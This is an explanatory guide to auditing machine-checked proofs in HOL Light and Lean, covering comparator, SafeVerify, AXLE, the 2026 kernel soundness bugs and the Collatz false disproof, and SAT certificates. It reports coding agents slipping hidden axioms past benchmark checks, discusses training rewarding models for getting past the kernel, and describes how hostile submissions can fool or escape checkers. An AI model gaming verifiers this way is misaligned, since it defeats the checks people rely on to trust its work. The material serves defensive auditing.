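2. He ran them again in a modified HOL Light that recorded the inferences and saved them to disk. This took about seven hours and produced 159 megabytes of compressed files.
3. He loaded the recorded inferences into HOL Zero, a small prover designed for checking other people's proofs, and into a fresh session of HOL Light. HOL Zero needed about six hours and HOL Light just over 30 minutes.
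4. In both programs he examined the display settings, the list of axioms and the final theorem.

The recorded inferences are data, so loading them runs none of the contributors' code. The altered lemma would not have reached the loading step, because its file fails to build in the modified HOL Light.

Both programs showed the same theorem, and the proof had added no axioms. Adams then compared the formal statement with the conjecture. It says that for every packing of spheres of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

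> number of sphere centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

If n is the number on the left, the spheres have a total volume of 4πn/3. A ball of radius r has a volume of 4πr³/3, so the spheres fill n/r³ of it, apart from small effects at its edge. Dividing both sides by r³ therefore shows that the density is at most π/√18 + c/r. The second term approaches zero as r grows, which leaves π/√18, or about 74 per cent. Adams also confirmed that the definition of a packing keeps the centres at least two units apart, so the spheres cannot overlap.

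Adams did not trace the remaining definitions, such as distance and ball. The theorem he checked also assumes three results that other parts of Flyspeck obtain by computation. One of them, a set of about 23,000 inequalities, took 5,000 hours of processing in about 600 separate sessions. Adams had worked on Flyspeck, so he did not count his audit as independent. The audit is better evidence for the method than for the Kepler conjecture.

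### Four levels of checking in Lean

Lean's manual describes four checks, each stricter than the one before:

| Check | What it adds | What the auditor still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double ticks in the editor | The theorem's own proof is complete and the kernel has accepted it | The imported files, including any axioms or unfinished proofs in them |
| `#print axioms` | Finds added axioms and unfinished proofs anywhere behind the theorem | The honesty of the people who wrote the code |
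| `lean4checker --fresh` | Finds theorems that never went through the kernel | That nobody has tampered with the computer, the stored files or the meaning of the statement |
| `comparator` with an external checker | Compares the theorem with the auditor's own statement, contains hostile code and adds a second kernel | The auditor's statement, the sandbox, comparator itself and at least one of the kernels |

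The ticks are enough for everyday work on one's own proofs and protect against unintentional bugs in tactics. Building the project without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. `#print axioms` does not recheck the stored proofs.

lean4checker doesn't. When Lean builds a file, it saves the resulting definitions and proofs in a file whose name ends in `.olean`. lean4checker reads them back and sends them through the kernel again. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, describe a case from its test collection, a file that adds a "proof" of `False` to Lean's records with kernel checking switched off. The term does not prove `False`, and the kernel rejects it on the second pass. The tool also catches some innocent faults, such as mistakes in how Lean keeps track of proofs that it checks in parallel. Lean has included it since version 4.28.0, under the name `leanchecker`.

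lean4checker uses the same kernel as Lean, so it repeats any mistake the kernel makes. It has no separate statement to compare with the theorem. It also does not validate the format of `.olean` files, so an attacker could exploit it with a malformed file. The auditor must build the submission before lean4checker can read it, and the build may already have run harmful code.

### Building a proof runs its author's code

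Lean executes parts of a source file while building it. This harmless line creates a file on the auditor's disk:

```lean
#eval IO.FS.writeFile "note.txt" "Lean wrote this during the build"
```

A hostile submission could replace the auditor's statement with an easier one, or the checker with a program that always reports success. Opening the file in an editor with Lean support is just as risky, because the editor has to process the file before it can mark any proof as checked. A project's build instructions may also be a Lean program, so the auditor should write new ones.

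Lean's users disagree about how much it matters to avoid compiling a submission before running comparator. In December 2025 one participant in a Lean community forum discussion thought this rule guarded only against attacks too sophisticated for the AI systems of the time and nearly all Lean users. That may have been right, but AI systems have improved since, and an auditor can follow the rule easily by starting from a fresh copy of the project on a machine that has never opened the submission.

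### How comparator checks a submission

In May 2025, Rute argued on the Lean community's forum that Lean needed an officially supported checker because the existing ones might rely on buggy components. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, later produced *Comparator* for the AIMO competitions, in which AI systems solve mathematics problems.

The auditor begins with a challenge file. For Grechuk's equation, it could contain the statement from earlier and one extra line:

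```lean
import Mathlib
set_option autoImplicit false

def NoIntegerSolutions : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z : ℤ, y^2 + x^3 * y + z^3 + 3 ≠ 0

theorem main : NoIntegerSolutions := sorry
```

The submitted file repeats the definition and the theorem, with a real proof in place of `sorry`. A short configuration file tells comparator what to check:

```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
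  "theorem_names": ["main"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Quot.sound", "Classical.choice"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The last line adds nanoda, an independently developed kernel written in Rust. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds the challenge file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can change. Apart from the system's device files, code in the sandbox can write only to the project's build folder.
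2. An export program, also in a sandbox, converts the built challenge file into plain data that lists its definitions, statements and proof terms.
3. Comparator builds and exports the submission in the same way. This is the only stage at which the submission's own code runs.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator checks that the two exports contain the same statement of `main` and the same version of every definition that the statement uses.
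5. It checks that the proof of `main` depends on no axioms except the permitted ones.
6. It sends the exported submission through Lean's kernel, and through nanoda as well if the auditor has enabled it.

Comparing the exports in step 4 catches most of the tricks with statements described earlier, including extra hypotheses. If a submission declares its own ordering on the integers, the exported statement refers to that ordering instead of Mathlib's. Changing the notation does not get around the comparison, because the export records how Lean interpreted the statement rather than what the author typed.

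Step 5 matters in practice. Xin and colleagues report that coding agents evaluated on *FormalQualBench*, Math Inc.'s collection of theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, have tried to slip in axioms that a text search would miss. Comparator's axiom check can catch them.

The `sorry` in the challenge file is harmless. Lean would normally let other proofs use the unproved theorem, but a submission that did so would depend on `sorryAx`, which is not a permitted axiom.

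Comparator is close to Adams's procedure, with the useful addition that the auditor writes the statement to be checked. Adams complained that some checkers only answered yes or no, which is little help to an auditor who can't see which theorem they checked. Comparator also answers yes or no, but the auditor knows which theorem the answer is about.

When a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof, the challenge file can leave a definition open for the submission to fill in. Suppose it asks for a proposition equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A submission can give the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator will accept this, so a person or another program has to judge whether the submission actually answers the question.

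### What comparator's acceptance guarantees

If comparator accepts a submission, each theorem named in the configuration file

- has the same statement as in the challenge file,
- uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and
- has a proof that Lean's kernel accepts.

The documentation for *Comparator* and Lean's manual together list the assumptions behind this guarantee:

- The auditor controls or trusts the project's build instructions and everything that the challenge file imports, directly or indirectly.
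- Nobody has previously compiled the submission, or any other potentially hostile file, in the same environment.
- The auditor has installed the sandbox and the export program, and is not running comparator from an account with special privileges.
- The sandbox works, and the submission does not escape from it.
- Lean's kernel is correct or, if nanoda has also accepted the proof, at least one of the two kernels is.
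- Lean's logic is sound, and comparator does its own part correctly.
- The challenge file means what the auditor thinks it means.

The assumption about the kernel is the easiest to strengthen. According to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference, some of the fixed kernel bugs also affected comparator, unless the auditor used an external checker too. The external checker nanoda is optional, and the sample configurations for both comparator and FormalQualBench leave it off, so an auditor of an untrusted proof should turn it on. Adams warned that a second checker adds less if the same team wrote it or it shares important code with the first, but nanoda comes from a different developer and uses a different programming language.

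Auditors can also rely less on the sandbox by building the submission on a disposable machine and copying the result across, since comparator accepts submissions that are already built. If they do use the sandbox, the machine should hold nothing private, because code inside the sandbox can read the entire file system. The recommended command for starting comparator works around a known weakness in landrun, the sandboxing program. Linux 7.1 is due to fix that weakness.

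### Faster checkers

Comparator is usually practical for checking a single proof but slow for checking thousands. Two other tools also compare a submission with a trusted statement.

*SafeVerify* takes two `.olean` files, one built from the trusted statement and one from the submission, and rechecks the contents of both with Lean's kernel. It then checks that the submission contains every theorem and definition in the trusted file, with the same types, and uses only the three standard axioms. Definitions must also have the same content, unless the trusted file left them open. SafeVerify rejects any proof that uses native evaluation. It rechecks the submitted file but not its imports, and the user has to provide the sandbox and build both files beforehand.

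AXLE is a free online service from Axiom Math, a company that develops AI provers. Its `verify_proof` tool rejects submissions that contain `sorry`, use other axioms, change the statement, or use functions that Lean marks as unsafe. It runs each request in a sandbox without network access. It doesn't rerun the kernel on the stored proofs, so it would accept the "proof" of `False` that lean4checker catches. By default, it also replaces the submission's import lines with a standard set. This stops a submission from importing an altered library, but it also prevents the service from checking an ordinary project spread over many files.

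Xin and colleagues, most of whom work at Axiom Math, ran all three tools on 1,000 requests drawn at random from the service's own traffic:

| | Comparator | SafeVerify | AXLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs sent through the kernel again | Everything in the exported submission | The submitted file, but not its imports | None |
| Median time per request | 95.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 0.97 seconds |
| Requests decided within ten minutes | 93.8% | 99.9% | 100% |

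Comparator timed out on 62 requests and agreed with AXLE on the other 938, but 880 of those were rejections. An auditor's worst mistake is accepting a bad proof, and only the 58 submissions that both tools accepted test for this. With no errors in 58 cases, AXLE's true rate of false acceptances could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The requests also came from ordinary users of the service, so they show very little about submissions designed to fool it.

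SafeVerify and AXLE disagreed on seven of the 999 submissions that both tools decided. In all seven cases, SafeVerify wrongly rejected a proof that AXLE had accepted, and the cause was the same. When an author marks a helper lemma as private, Lean adds the name of the containing file to the lemma's internal name. The same lemma therefore had different names in the trusted file and the submission, and SafeVerify reported the trusted file's lemma as missing. AXLE accepted only 58 of the 999 submissions, so SafeVerify wrongly rejected about one good proof in eight. An auditor who gets a rejection from SafeVerify should read the error message before concluding that the proof is wrong.

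Axiom Math warns in its *verify_proof* documentation that a sufficiently creative adversary can make an invalid proof appear valid, and advises users with untrusted code to run a stricter tool as well. AXLE is therefore best used to discard failed attempts quickly, and comparator to check any proof the auditor intends to rely on. The weakness may matter more in training, which is one of AXLE's main uses. A model that found a way past the kernel would be rewarded for it, and further training would make the trick more common. Xin and colleagues say they have not seen this in their traffic.

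For proofs like Hellwig's, which declare published theorems as axioms, an auditor using AXLE could write those axioms into the trusted statement. The submission may then use them only if it declares them in exactly the same form, so the author cannot quietly strengthen a cited result. AXLE also lets users permit native-evaluation axioms by giving a pattern for their names, but Axiom Math advises against this for untrusted code, because an author can give a false axiom a matching name.

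### Versions, caches and repeated builds

Adams's first reason for doubting a large formal proof was that the final version of the published files might not build, or might build without proving the claimed theorem. Lean projects face the same risk, because a proof that works with one version of Mathlib often fails with the next. So the proof, like its list of axioms, should come with the exact versions of Lean and every library it uses.

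The meaning of the challenge file depends on library definitions as well as its wording, and those definitions can change. *Lean Eval*, a benchmark from Lean's developers that uses comparator to accept or reject every submission, supports two versions of Lean, each with its own fixed set of libraries. Its automated tests check that the problem statements compile with both versions, but not that they mean the same thing in each. Every result is recorded with the Lean version and the exact revision of the benchmark, so a reader can tell which statement the submission proved.

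Pinning versions can also preserve old faults. Earlier instructions for the same benchmark, in leanprover's *lean-eval*, warned that release 0.1.15 of landrun lacked fixes that comparator's sandbox needs. FormalQualBench's instructions call for an even older release, 0.1.14. SafeVerify has versions for Lean releases as old as 4.9.0, which auditors need to check some AI provers' published proofs, but their kernels lack all later fixes. The safest course is to reproduce the result with the original versions and then check it again with current ones, although the second check may require repairs to the proof.

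Lean Eval's current setup makes it easier to keep the tools consistent, because Lean now comes with matching versions of comparator, the export program and nanoda. Only the sandbox needs a separate installation on Linux, and Lean Eval now uses bubblewrap for this instead of landrun. The benchmark always requires both kernels to accept a proof. Before comparator starts, the benchmark also removes the submission's folders from the places where the computer looks for programs, so a submission can't supply a fake checker under the right name.

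Most people download a compiled copy of Mathlib, known as a cache, instead of building the library. According to comparator's documentation, an auditor can do this if they trust the cache. A false proof in an altered cache should fail when comparator sends it through the kernel. An altered definition is more dangerous because the challenge file and the submission would both use it, so their statements would still match. For an important result, the auditor can rule this out by building the libraries from source on a clean machine.

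Comparator checks the new build directly, so the rebuilt files do not have to match the author's byte for byte. A second auditor can repeat the whole process with only the source code, the challenge file, the configuration file and the list of versions.

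## Can a proof checker accept a false proof?

In July 2026, Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted a "disproof" of a famous conjecture that nobody has disproved. Comparator's guarantee holds only if the logic is sound and at least one kernel is correct, and for a few days some users had no correct kernel.

A checker can accept something false in three ways. First, the logic may be inconsistent, meaning that its rules lead to a contradiction even when applied correctly. An early version of Per Martin-Löf's type theory, a forerunner of Lean's logic, was inconsistent. It had a type of all types, from which Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction. Lean uses a hierarchy of universes to block his argument. Every correct checker for an inconsistent logic will accept the contradiction, so running a second checker doesn't help.

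A checker may also implement a sound logic incorrectly, as in the Collatz case described below. A second checker can help in such cases.

Finally, the fault may be in the software around the kernel. Trail of Bits' "proof" of Fermat's last theorem relied on a faulty text function, and the company stressed that this was not a kernel soundness issue. It found the fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

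### Why one proof of False is enough

Lean defines `False` as a proposition that nothing can prove. To use a proof of some other proposition, one goes through the ways in which somebody could have built it. A proof of "p or q" has two possible forms, so there are two cases to deal with. A proof of `False` has no possible form, which leaves no cases, and any conclusion follows at once:

```lean
theorem anything (P : Prop) (h : False) : P := False.elim h
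```

This theorem is correct and harmless as long as nobody can supply `h`. If a fault in the kernel lets someone obtain a proof `oops : False`, then `anything RiemannHypothesis oops` proves the Riemann hypothesis, and `anything (¬ RiemannHypothesis) oops` proves its negation.

A soundness bug in one part of the kernel can affect proofs about unrelated subjects. A mistake in handling a rarely used data type is enough to "prove" a theorem about prime numbers. Exploiting the bug doesn't require an extra axiom, so `#print axioms` may show nothing unusual.

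Discovering a soundness bug doesn't refute earlier theorems. A proof is in doubt only if its acceptance depended on the faulty step, and an auditor can check this by running the proof through a corrected kernel.

### The Collatz case

The Collatz rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Repeating the rule from 6 gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The Collatz conjecture is that every starting number eventually leads to 1.

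On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the conjecture. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent kernel, accepted it. These details come from de Moura's postmortem, which forum user skybrian excerpted at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The reduction mattered because a disproof of an open conjecture could conceivably be right, whereas a proof of `False` must come from an inconsistent logic or faulty software. A short proof also makes it easier to see which. The developers pushed a fix one hour after the report, Joachim Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

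De Moura classifies the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's theory. In Lean, the definition of a new data type may place that type inside an existing one. For example, a tree can be a node that holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary one. In some cases the auxiliary definition left out an argument that seemed to play no role, and the kernel never checked whether that argument made sense. A program could exploit this by passing the definition directly to the kernel, but ordinary Lean source could not, because the elaborator checks the argument first.

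Nanoda did check that argument, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled projections, which are expressions that take one field out of a structure. The part of Kumar's proof that Lean's kernel did not inspect contained an expression that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted, so the same file passed both checkers even though they had no bug in common.

Jeremy Chen had reported nanoda's fault, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that both faults were found in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. Breitner's explanation is more worrying for an auditor, because updating nanoda protects against an attack that copies a published bug report, but not against a model that can find a new pair of bugs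 by itself.

Lean4lean, a third checker, had the same fault as Lean's kernel because its code for these data types is ported from the official code. Comparator did not protect against the fault when it ran only Lean's kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

### Searching for proofs of False

Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. The Lean 4 developers extended the kernel, mostly for speed, with arithmetic on very large numbers, nested data types and built-in projections. These extensions introduced some soundness bugs. The two faults in the Collatz case concerned nested data types and projections.

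Lean 3 may also have a clean record because few people were looking for bugs. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several soundness bugs in Lean 4's kernel within two months.

By 22 July Patrick Hulin had found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could exploit it only while running in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator. The Collatz disproof appeared on 25 July. More fixes followed in August, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists another bug that affected comparator unless it also ran an external checker such as nanoda.

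The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, which Lean's developers fixed in September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models.

The first concerned the kernel's record of which terms it had already found equal. After confirming a = b and b = c, the kernel would also accept a = c. This inference is valid, but the kernel's direct test for equality is incomplete and might have failed to confirm a = c. Whether the kernel accepted an equality could therefore depend on which comparisons it had made earlier. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a recursion rule whose behaviour did not match its type.

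The second bug was in a test of whether something is a proposition. When the test was inconclusive, the kernel assumed the answer was no instead of rejecting the term, which disabled a safeguard against extracting data from proofs. Lean needs this safeguard because it treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. If a function could extract the number 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same proposition, then 0 would equal 1.

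The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that supports compiled Lean programs, rather than in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory to determine when to free it. Forcing a 32-bit counter past its maximum corrupted the object, and on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to produce a proof of `False`. This fault in surrounding software affected the verdict through the kernel, so the second and third kinds of failure are not always easy to separate.

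The same release added precautions. The kernel now type-checks the recursion rules it generates, and by default it does not compute numbers larger than 128 megabytes. Lean also requires a newer version of GMP, an arithmetic library, because bugs in older versions could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

Selsam's three faults all need deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who only build their own code. Here are the faults from July to September that matter for untrusted proofs, with what the developers reported about the two best-known external checkers:

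| Fault | Fixed in Lean | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested data type | 28 July | Did not share it, but an older version had another fault | Shared it |
| Failure to recognise some types as possible propositions | 10 August | Protected users who ran it | Not reported |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier ones | 14 September | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
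| Data taken out of a proof | 14 September | Accepted the same false proof | Believed not to share it |
| Overflowing reference counter | 14 September | Unaffected, since it does not use Lean's runtime | Not reported, but it is itself a Lean program |

### How much does a second checker help?

De Moura concludes that cross-checking still works. The false disproof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, and a current version of nanoda would have stopped it. Lean FRO has promised to invest in hardening, testing and more independent kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for having several kernels, that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. That is generally true, but a file can also exploit a different bug in each kernel, as the Collatz file did.

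If checkers fail independently and each wrongly accepts one bad proof in a thousand, two checkers will both accept one in a million, and three will all accept one in a billion.

Now suppose that a tenth of the bad proofs that fool the first checker also fool the second, perhaps because both developers misread the same rule. The pair then accepts one bad proof in ten thousand, a hundred times more than if their errors were independent. If every other checker contains the same misreading, adding more checkers can't bring the rate below one in ten thousand.

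These rates apply to bad proofs that arrive at random, which is a reasonable model of honest mistakes but not of a search. Even if the one-in-a-million figure is right, a system that tries a million bad proofs and submits whatever passes has about a 63 per cent chance (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰) of finding one that both checkers accept.

An attacker can also search for faults in one checker at a time. If it takes about a thousand attempts to find a fault in each of two checkers, and both exploits fit into one file, the attacker needs about two thousand attempts instead of a million. Each extra checker then adds about a thousand attempts, rather than multiplying the total by a thousand as the independence calculation assumes.

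Exploits for two checkers can't always be combined in one file, because each checker must also accept the exploit meant for the other. The most useful fault for an attacker makes one checker skip part of the file, since that part can then hold an exploit for a different checker. The Collatz disproof used this method.

A second kernel is still worth running. A current nanoda would have caught four of the five faults in the table. That suggests roughly a fivefold reduction in risk, far less than a thousandfold, and the sample is very small. The figure also depends on keeping both kernels up to date. Because the exported proof is plain data, an auditor can keep it and recheck it whenever someone fixes a new bug.

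The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of Lean checkers, gives a broader view of how errors overlap. In February 2026, Breitner reported in the discussion Wieser had started that the arena had five checkers. By late November it had 36 entries and had run them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Nine entries accepted at least one invalid proof.

Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, a test of recursion rules for nested data types. The six are written in Rust, Fortran, C++, Lean and Vow. Judging by their names, two pairs are closely related, which leaves four separate designs. If we count only the more accurate program from each pair, the four programs each made two to four errors on the 97 invalid proofs. If those errors had fallen at random, the chance of all four sharing one would have been about 1 in 19,000. Using the less accurate program from each pair, which made five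 or six errors, raises the chance to about 1 in 5,000. This shared error is the most striking overlap in the results, so these odds somewhat exaggerate the case, but errors evidently cluster where the rules are hard to implement.

Checkers are even less independent when they share ancestry. Several entries are versions of one program, though the developer of another describes it as "Not a nanoda fork" (Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*). An AI agent, Claude Code, wrote the entire Vow entry (Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*). Several kernels written by one model may contain the same errors even if they share no code.

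The official kernel now rejects all 97 invalid proofs in the arena, but a perfect score is also limited evidence of soundness, because people design these tests around mistakes they have thought of. The next soundness bug will probably be a mistake the tests' designers did not anticipate.

### Should the kernel be smaller?

Paulson responded to the Collatz case in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on his blog Machine Logic. He wrote that he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too. He objects to how much machinery Lean's kernel contains.

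In HOL Light and Isabelle, code outside the kernel defines data types and recursive functions. It constructs each new type out of simpler objects and proves the type's properties with the kernel's basic rules. If this code contains a mistake like the one in the Collatz case, some step of the proof fails and the user sees an error. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel itself has to handle such definitions, so the same mistake can produce a false theorem.

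Three of the five faults in the table support Paulson's view, because they concern nested data types, recursion rules and projections. A small kernel would protect less against the reference counter fault, since corrupted memory can cause errors in a short program as well as a long one.

Lean's larger kernel can evaluate functions, which makes `decide` practical for small calculations. Lean also keeps complete proof terms for other programs to check, while HOL systems normally don't. A system with proof terms could have a smaller kernel, but doing the same work with fewer rules would make the terms longer and slower to check.

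De Moura's remedy and Paulson's are compatible. A smaller kernel should contain fewer faults, and a second kernel makes it less likely that a remaining fault will let a false proof through. For Lean, though, moving data types out of the kernel would require redesigning the foundations on which all of Mathlib is built. It is more practical to keep Lean's current rules and prove that a checker follows them.

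### Checkers with a proof of correctness

Carneiro started this work with Lean4Lean, the project behind the lean4lean checker. The checker can process all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the official kernel. He wrote it in Lean, so one can state and prove theorems about it in Lean itself.

To verify the checker, Carneiro first defines Lean's typing rules as a mathematical relation, independently of any program. He then proves that the rules have sensible properties, for instance that adding an unused assumption doesn't invalidate a derivation. Finally, he proves that functions in the checker give only answers that the rules allow. This work has already exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

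Much remains unproved. Carneiro says the largest missing piece on the theoretical side is a specification of which rules a valid data type definition adds to the logic. The project's file guide on Reservoir, Lean's package index, still describes one file as "conjectures about the typing relation". The Collatz bug, which lean4lean had copied from the official kernel, concerned data type definitions, so the partial verification did not protect against it.

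In November 2026, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative used two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In a joint statement, they said that both checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). This guarantee is relative to set theory, for reasons explained below.

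Con-leche is written in Lean and con-ron in Rust. In the Lean Kernel Arena, neither gives a wrong answer, but each declines to accept or reject three of the invalid proofs and six of the valid ones. Both are verified and still check Mathlib faster than the official kernel, which needs almost 34 minutes of computing time. Con-leche needs 17 minutes and con-ron less than 10.

A theorem that a checker never accepts a false proof doesn't show that the checker accepts valid ones, because a program that declined every file would also satisfy the theorem. The arena's valid proofs are therefore needed too, and they show that con-leche and con-ron can handle most of what people write.

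The theorem also has premises of its own:

- The formal description of Lean's rules must be faithful. If it contains a mistake, the proof shows that the checker follows the wrong rules.
- The program that runs must behave like the program in the theorem. A compiler error, a hardware fault or an overflowing reference counter could still change the answer.
- Something had to check the proof of correctness. A faulty checker might well accept a false proof that it is correct, so its approval of its own proof is weak evidence. Approval from unrelated checkers is better.
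- The theory used to justify Lean's rules must be consistent.

More reading and testing can make the first three more secure, but the fourth has a limit that engineering cannot remove.

### What the consistency of Lean's logic rests on

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose Lean could prove, from its standard axioms alone, both that con-leche never accepts a proof of `False` and that con-leche accepts every valid Lean proof. Lean would then have proved that it has no valid proof of `False`, and so that it is consistent. This is possible only if Lean is inconsistent.

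Because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a soundness theorem for a full Lean checker has to assume something stronger than Lean's own logic. Even without that limit, a consistency proof inside Lean would not reassure a sceptic, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

The stronger assumption is that the set theory ZFC remains consistent with the addition of n inaccessible cardinals, for each number n. *The Type Theory of Lean* (Carneiro, 2019) shows that Lean's logic is consistent if this assumption holds. An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the sets below it form a universe satisfying all the axioms of ZFC. Roughly, each one is used to interpret one of the universes in Lean's hierarchy. A contradiction in Lean would then give a contradiction in ZFC with some number of inaccessible cardinals added.

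Any single Lean proof is finite and uses only finitely many universes, which offers a partial way around Gödel's theorem. For any fixed number of universes, Lean can in principle use higher ones to prove that the logic restricted to that number is consistent. A checker that rejected proofs above that level could then be proved sound from Lean's standard axioms. But Lean can't prove one theorem covering all levels at once, because that would establish its own consistency.

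Consistency is also not enough, because a consistent system can prove false statements about numbers. If Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" gives a system that is still consistent, even though the new axiom is false.

Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, therefore prove a closer connection. They consider statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers, which include the Collatz conjecture and a form of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean can prove such a statement exactly when ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals can. So anyone who trusts that set theory to prove only true statements of this kind can extend the same trust to Lean's logic. (The extra axioms have to be read as a list, with one for each n. A single axiom supplying infinitely many inaccessible cardinals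 at once would prove Lean's consistency, which Lean cannot do.)

Carneiro's original proof doesn't apply directly to Lean 4. He explains that nested data types, and a new rule that equates a structure with the collection of its fields, change the theory significantly. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of these changes, but the argument for the current logic still has a gap. Nobody has derived a contradiction from that logic. The bugs of 2026 were all in programs, and the developers fixed them without changing the logic.

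## What does a solver's certificate prove?

Some proofs depend on a search that is too large for a proof assistant to carry out, such as ruling out every way to colour several thousand numbers. Mathematicians usually give the search to a solver, a fast and complicated program that rarely has a proof of correctness. An auditor can still rely on the solver's answer if it comes with evidence that a simpler program can check.

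*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the general method. A certifying algorithm returns a certificate along with its answer. A checker reads the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts or rejects them. If a correct checker accepts them, the answer is right for this input, even if the algorithm fails on others.

Their first example is deciding whether the points in a network can each be coloured red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. The certificate is the colouring if one exists, and otherwise a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible when the number of lines is odd. The user only has to understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, but whoever wrote the algorithm also had to know that an odd loop exists whenever a colouring doesn't.

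SAT solvers, which decide whether logical statements can all be true together, similarly give one of two answers. Their input is a list of clauses, each of which joins variables or negated variables with "or". If the solver answers "satisfiable", the certificate assigns true or false to each variable, and the checker confirms that every clause contains at least one true variable or negated variable. If the solver answers "unsatisfiable", the certificate must rule out every assignment. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, too many to list, so the certificate must be a derivation. No known format keeps these derivations short for every formula.

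### A refutation in two steps

Each of these four clauses rules out one of the four possible assignments to x and y:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

The first step of the certificate adds x as clause 5. To test this step, the checker assumes ¬x. Clause 1 then forces y and clause 2 forces ¬y, which is a conflict, so x must be true. The second step adds the empty clause, which contains nothing that could be true. Clause 5 gives x, clause 3 then forces y, and clause 4 forces ¬y, which is again a conflict, so the original four clauses cannot all be true.

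This test has the name reverse unit propagation, or RUP. The checker assumes that the new clause is false, follows what the other clauses force, and accepts the new clause if it reaches a conflict. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, uses the same example to explain LRAT, a common certificate format. With 1 for x, 2 for y and a minus sign for "not", the certificate is

```text
5 1 0 1 2 0
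6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The zeros are separators. The first line adds clause 5, which contains only x, and lists clauses 1 and 2 as the hints that lead to the conflict. The second line adds the empty clause, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints.

The older DRAT format leaves out the numbering and the hints, so its version is just `1 0` and `0`. According to Heule (2016), in *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker*, the design goals included compact proofs that solvers could write easily. As a result, the checker must find the relevant clauses itself. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, note that testing a single step may involve thousands of forced values. They introduced LRAT so that the checker could follow hints instead of searching, which also makes the checker simple enough to verify.

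DRAT-trim, an unverified program, can do the search and convert a DRAT proof to LRAT. The auditor doesn't have to trust the conversion, because a verified checker will reject a bad result. Some solvers, such as CaDiCaL, now write LRAT directly.

Both formats also let a solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves time and memory. The checker doesn't have to verify deletions, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

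### Steps that do not follow from the formula

A clause that passes the RUP test is a logical consequence of the earlier clauses. DRAT and LRAT also allow steps that only preserve satisfiability. If some assignment satisfied the formula before such a step, some assignment, possibly a different one, satisfies it afterwards. This is enough for a refutation because no assignment satisfies the empty clause at the end, so none satisfied the formula at the start.

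Suppose the formula is just x ∨ y. It doesn't imply x, because y could be true and x false. A solver may still add the clause x, because no clause contains ¬x, so changing x to true cannot make any clause false.

The general rule is RAT, short for resolution asymmetric tautology. The solver picks one literal l (a variable or its negation) in the new clause C. For every existing clause D that contains ¬l, the checker joins C to the rest of D with "or", and the result must pass the RUP test or be trivially true. If an assignment satisfies the old clauses but not C, changing l to true makes C true, and each such D stays true because another literal in it was already true.

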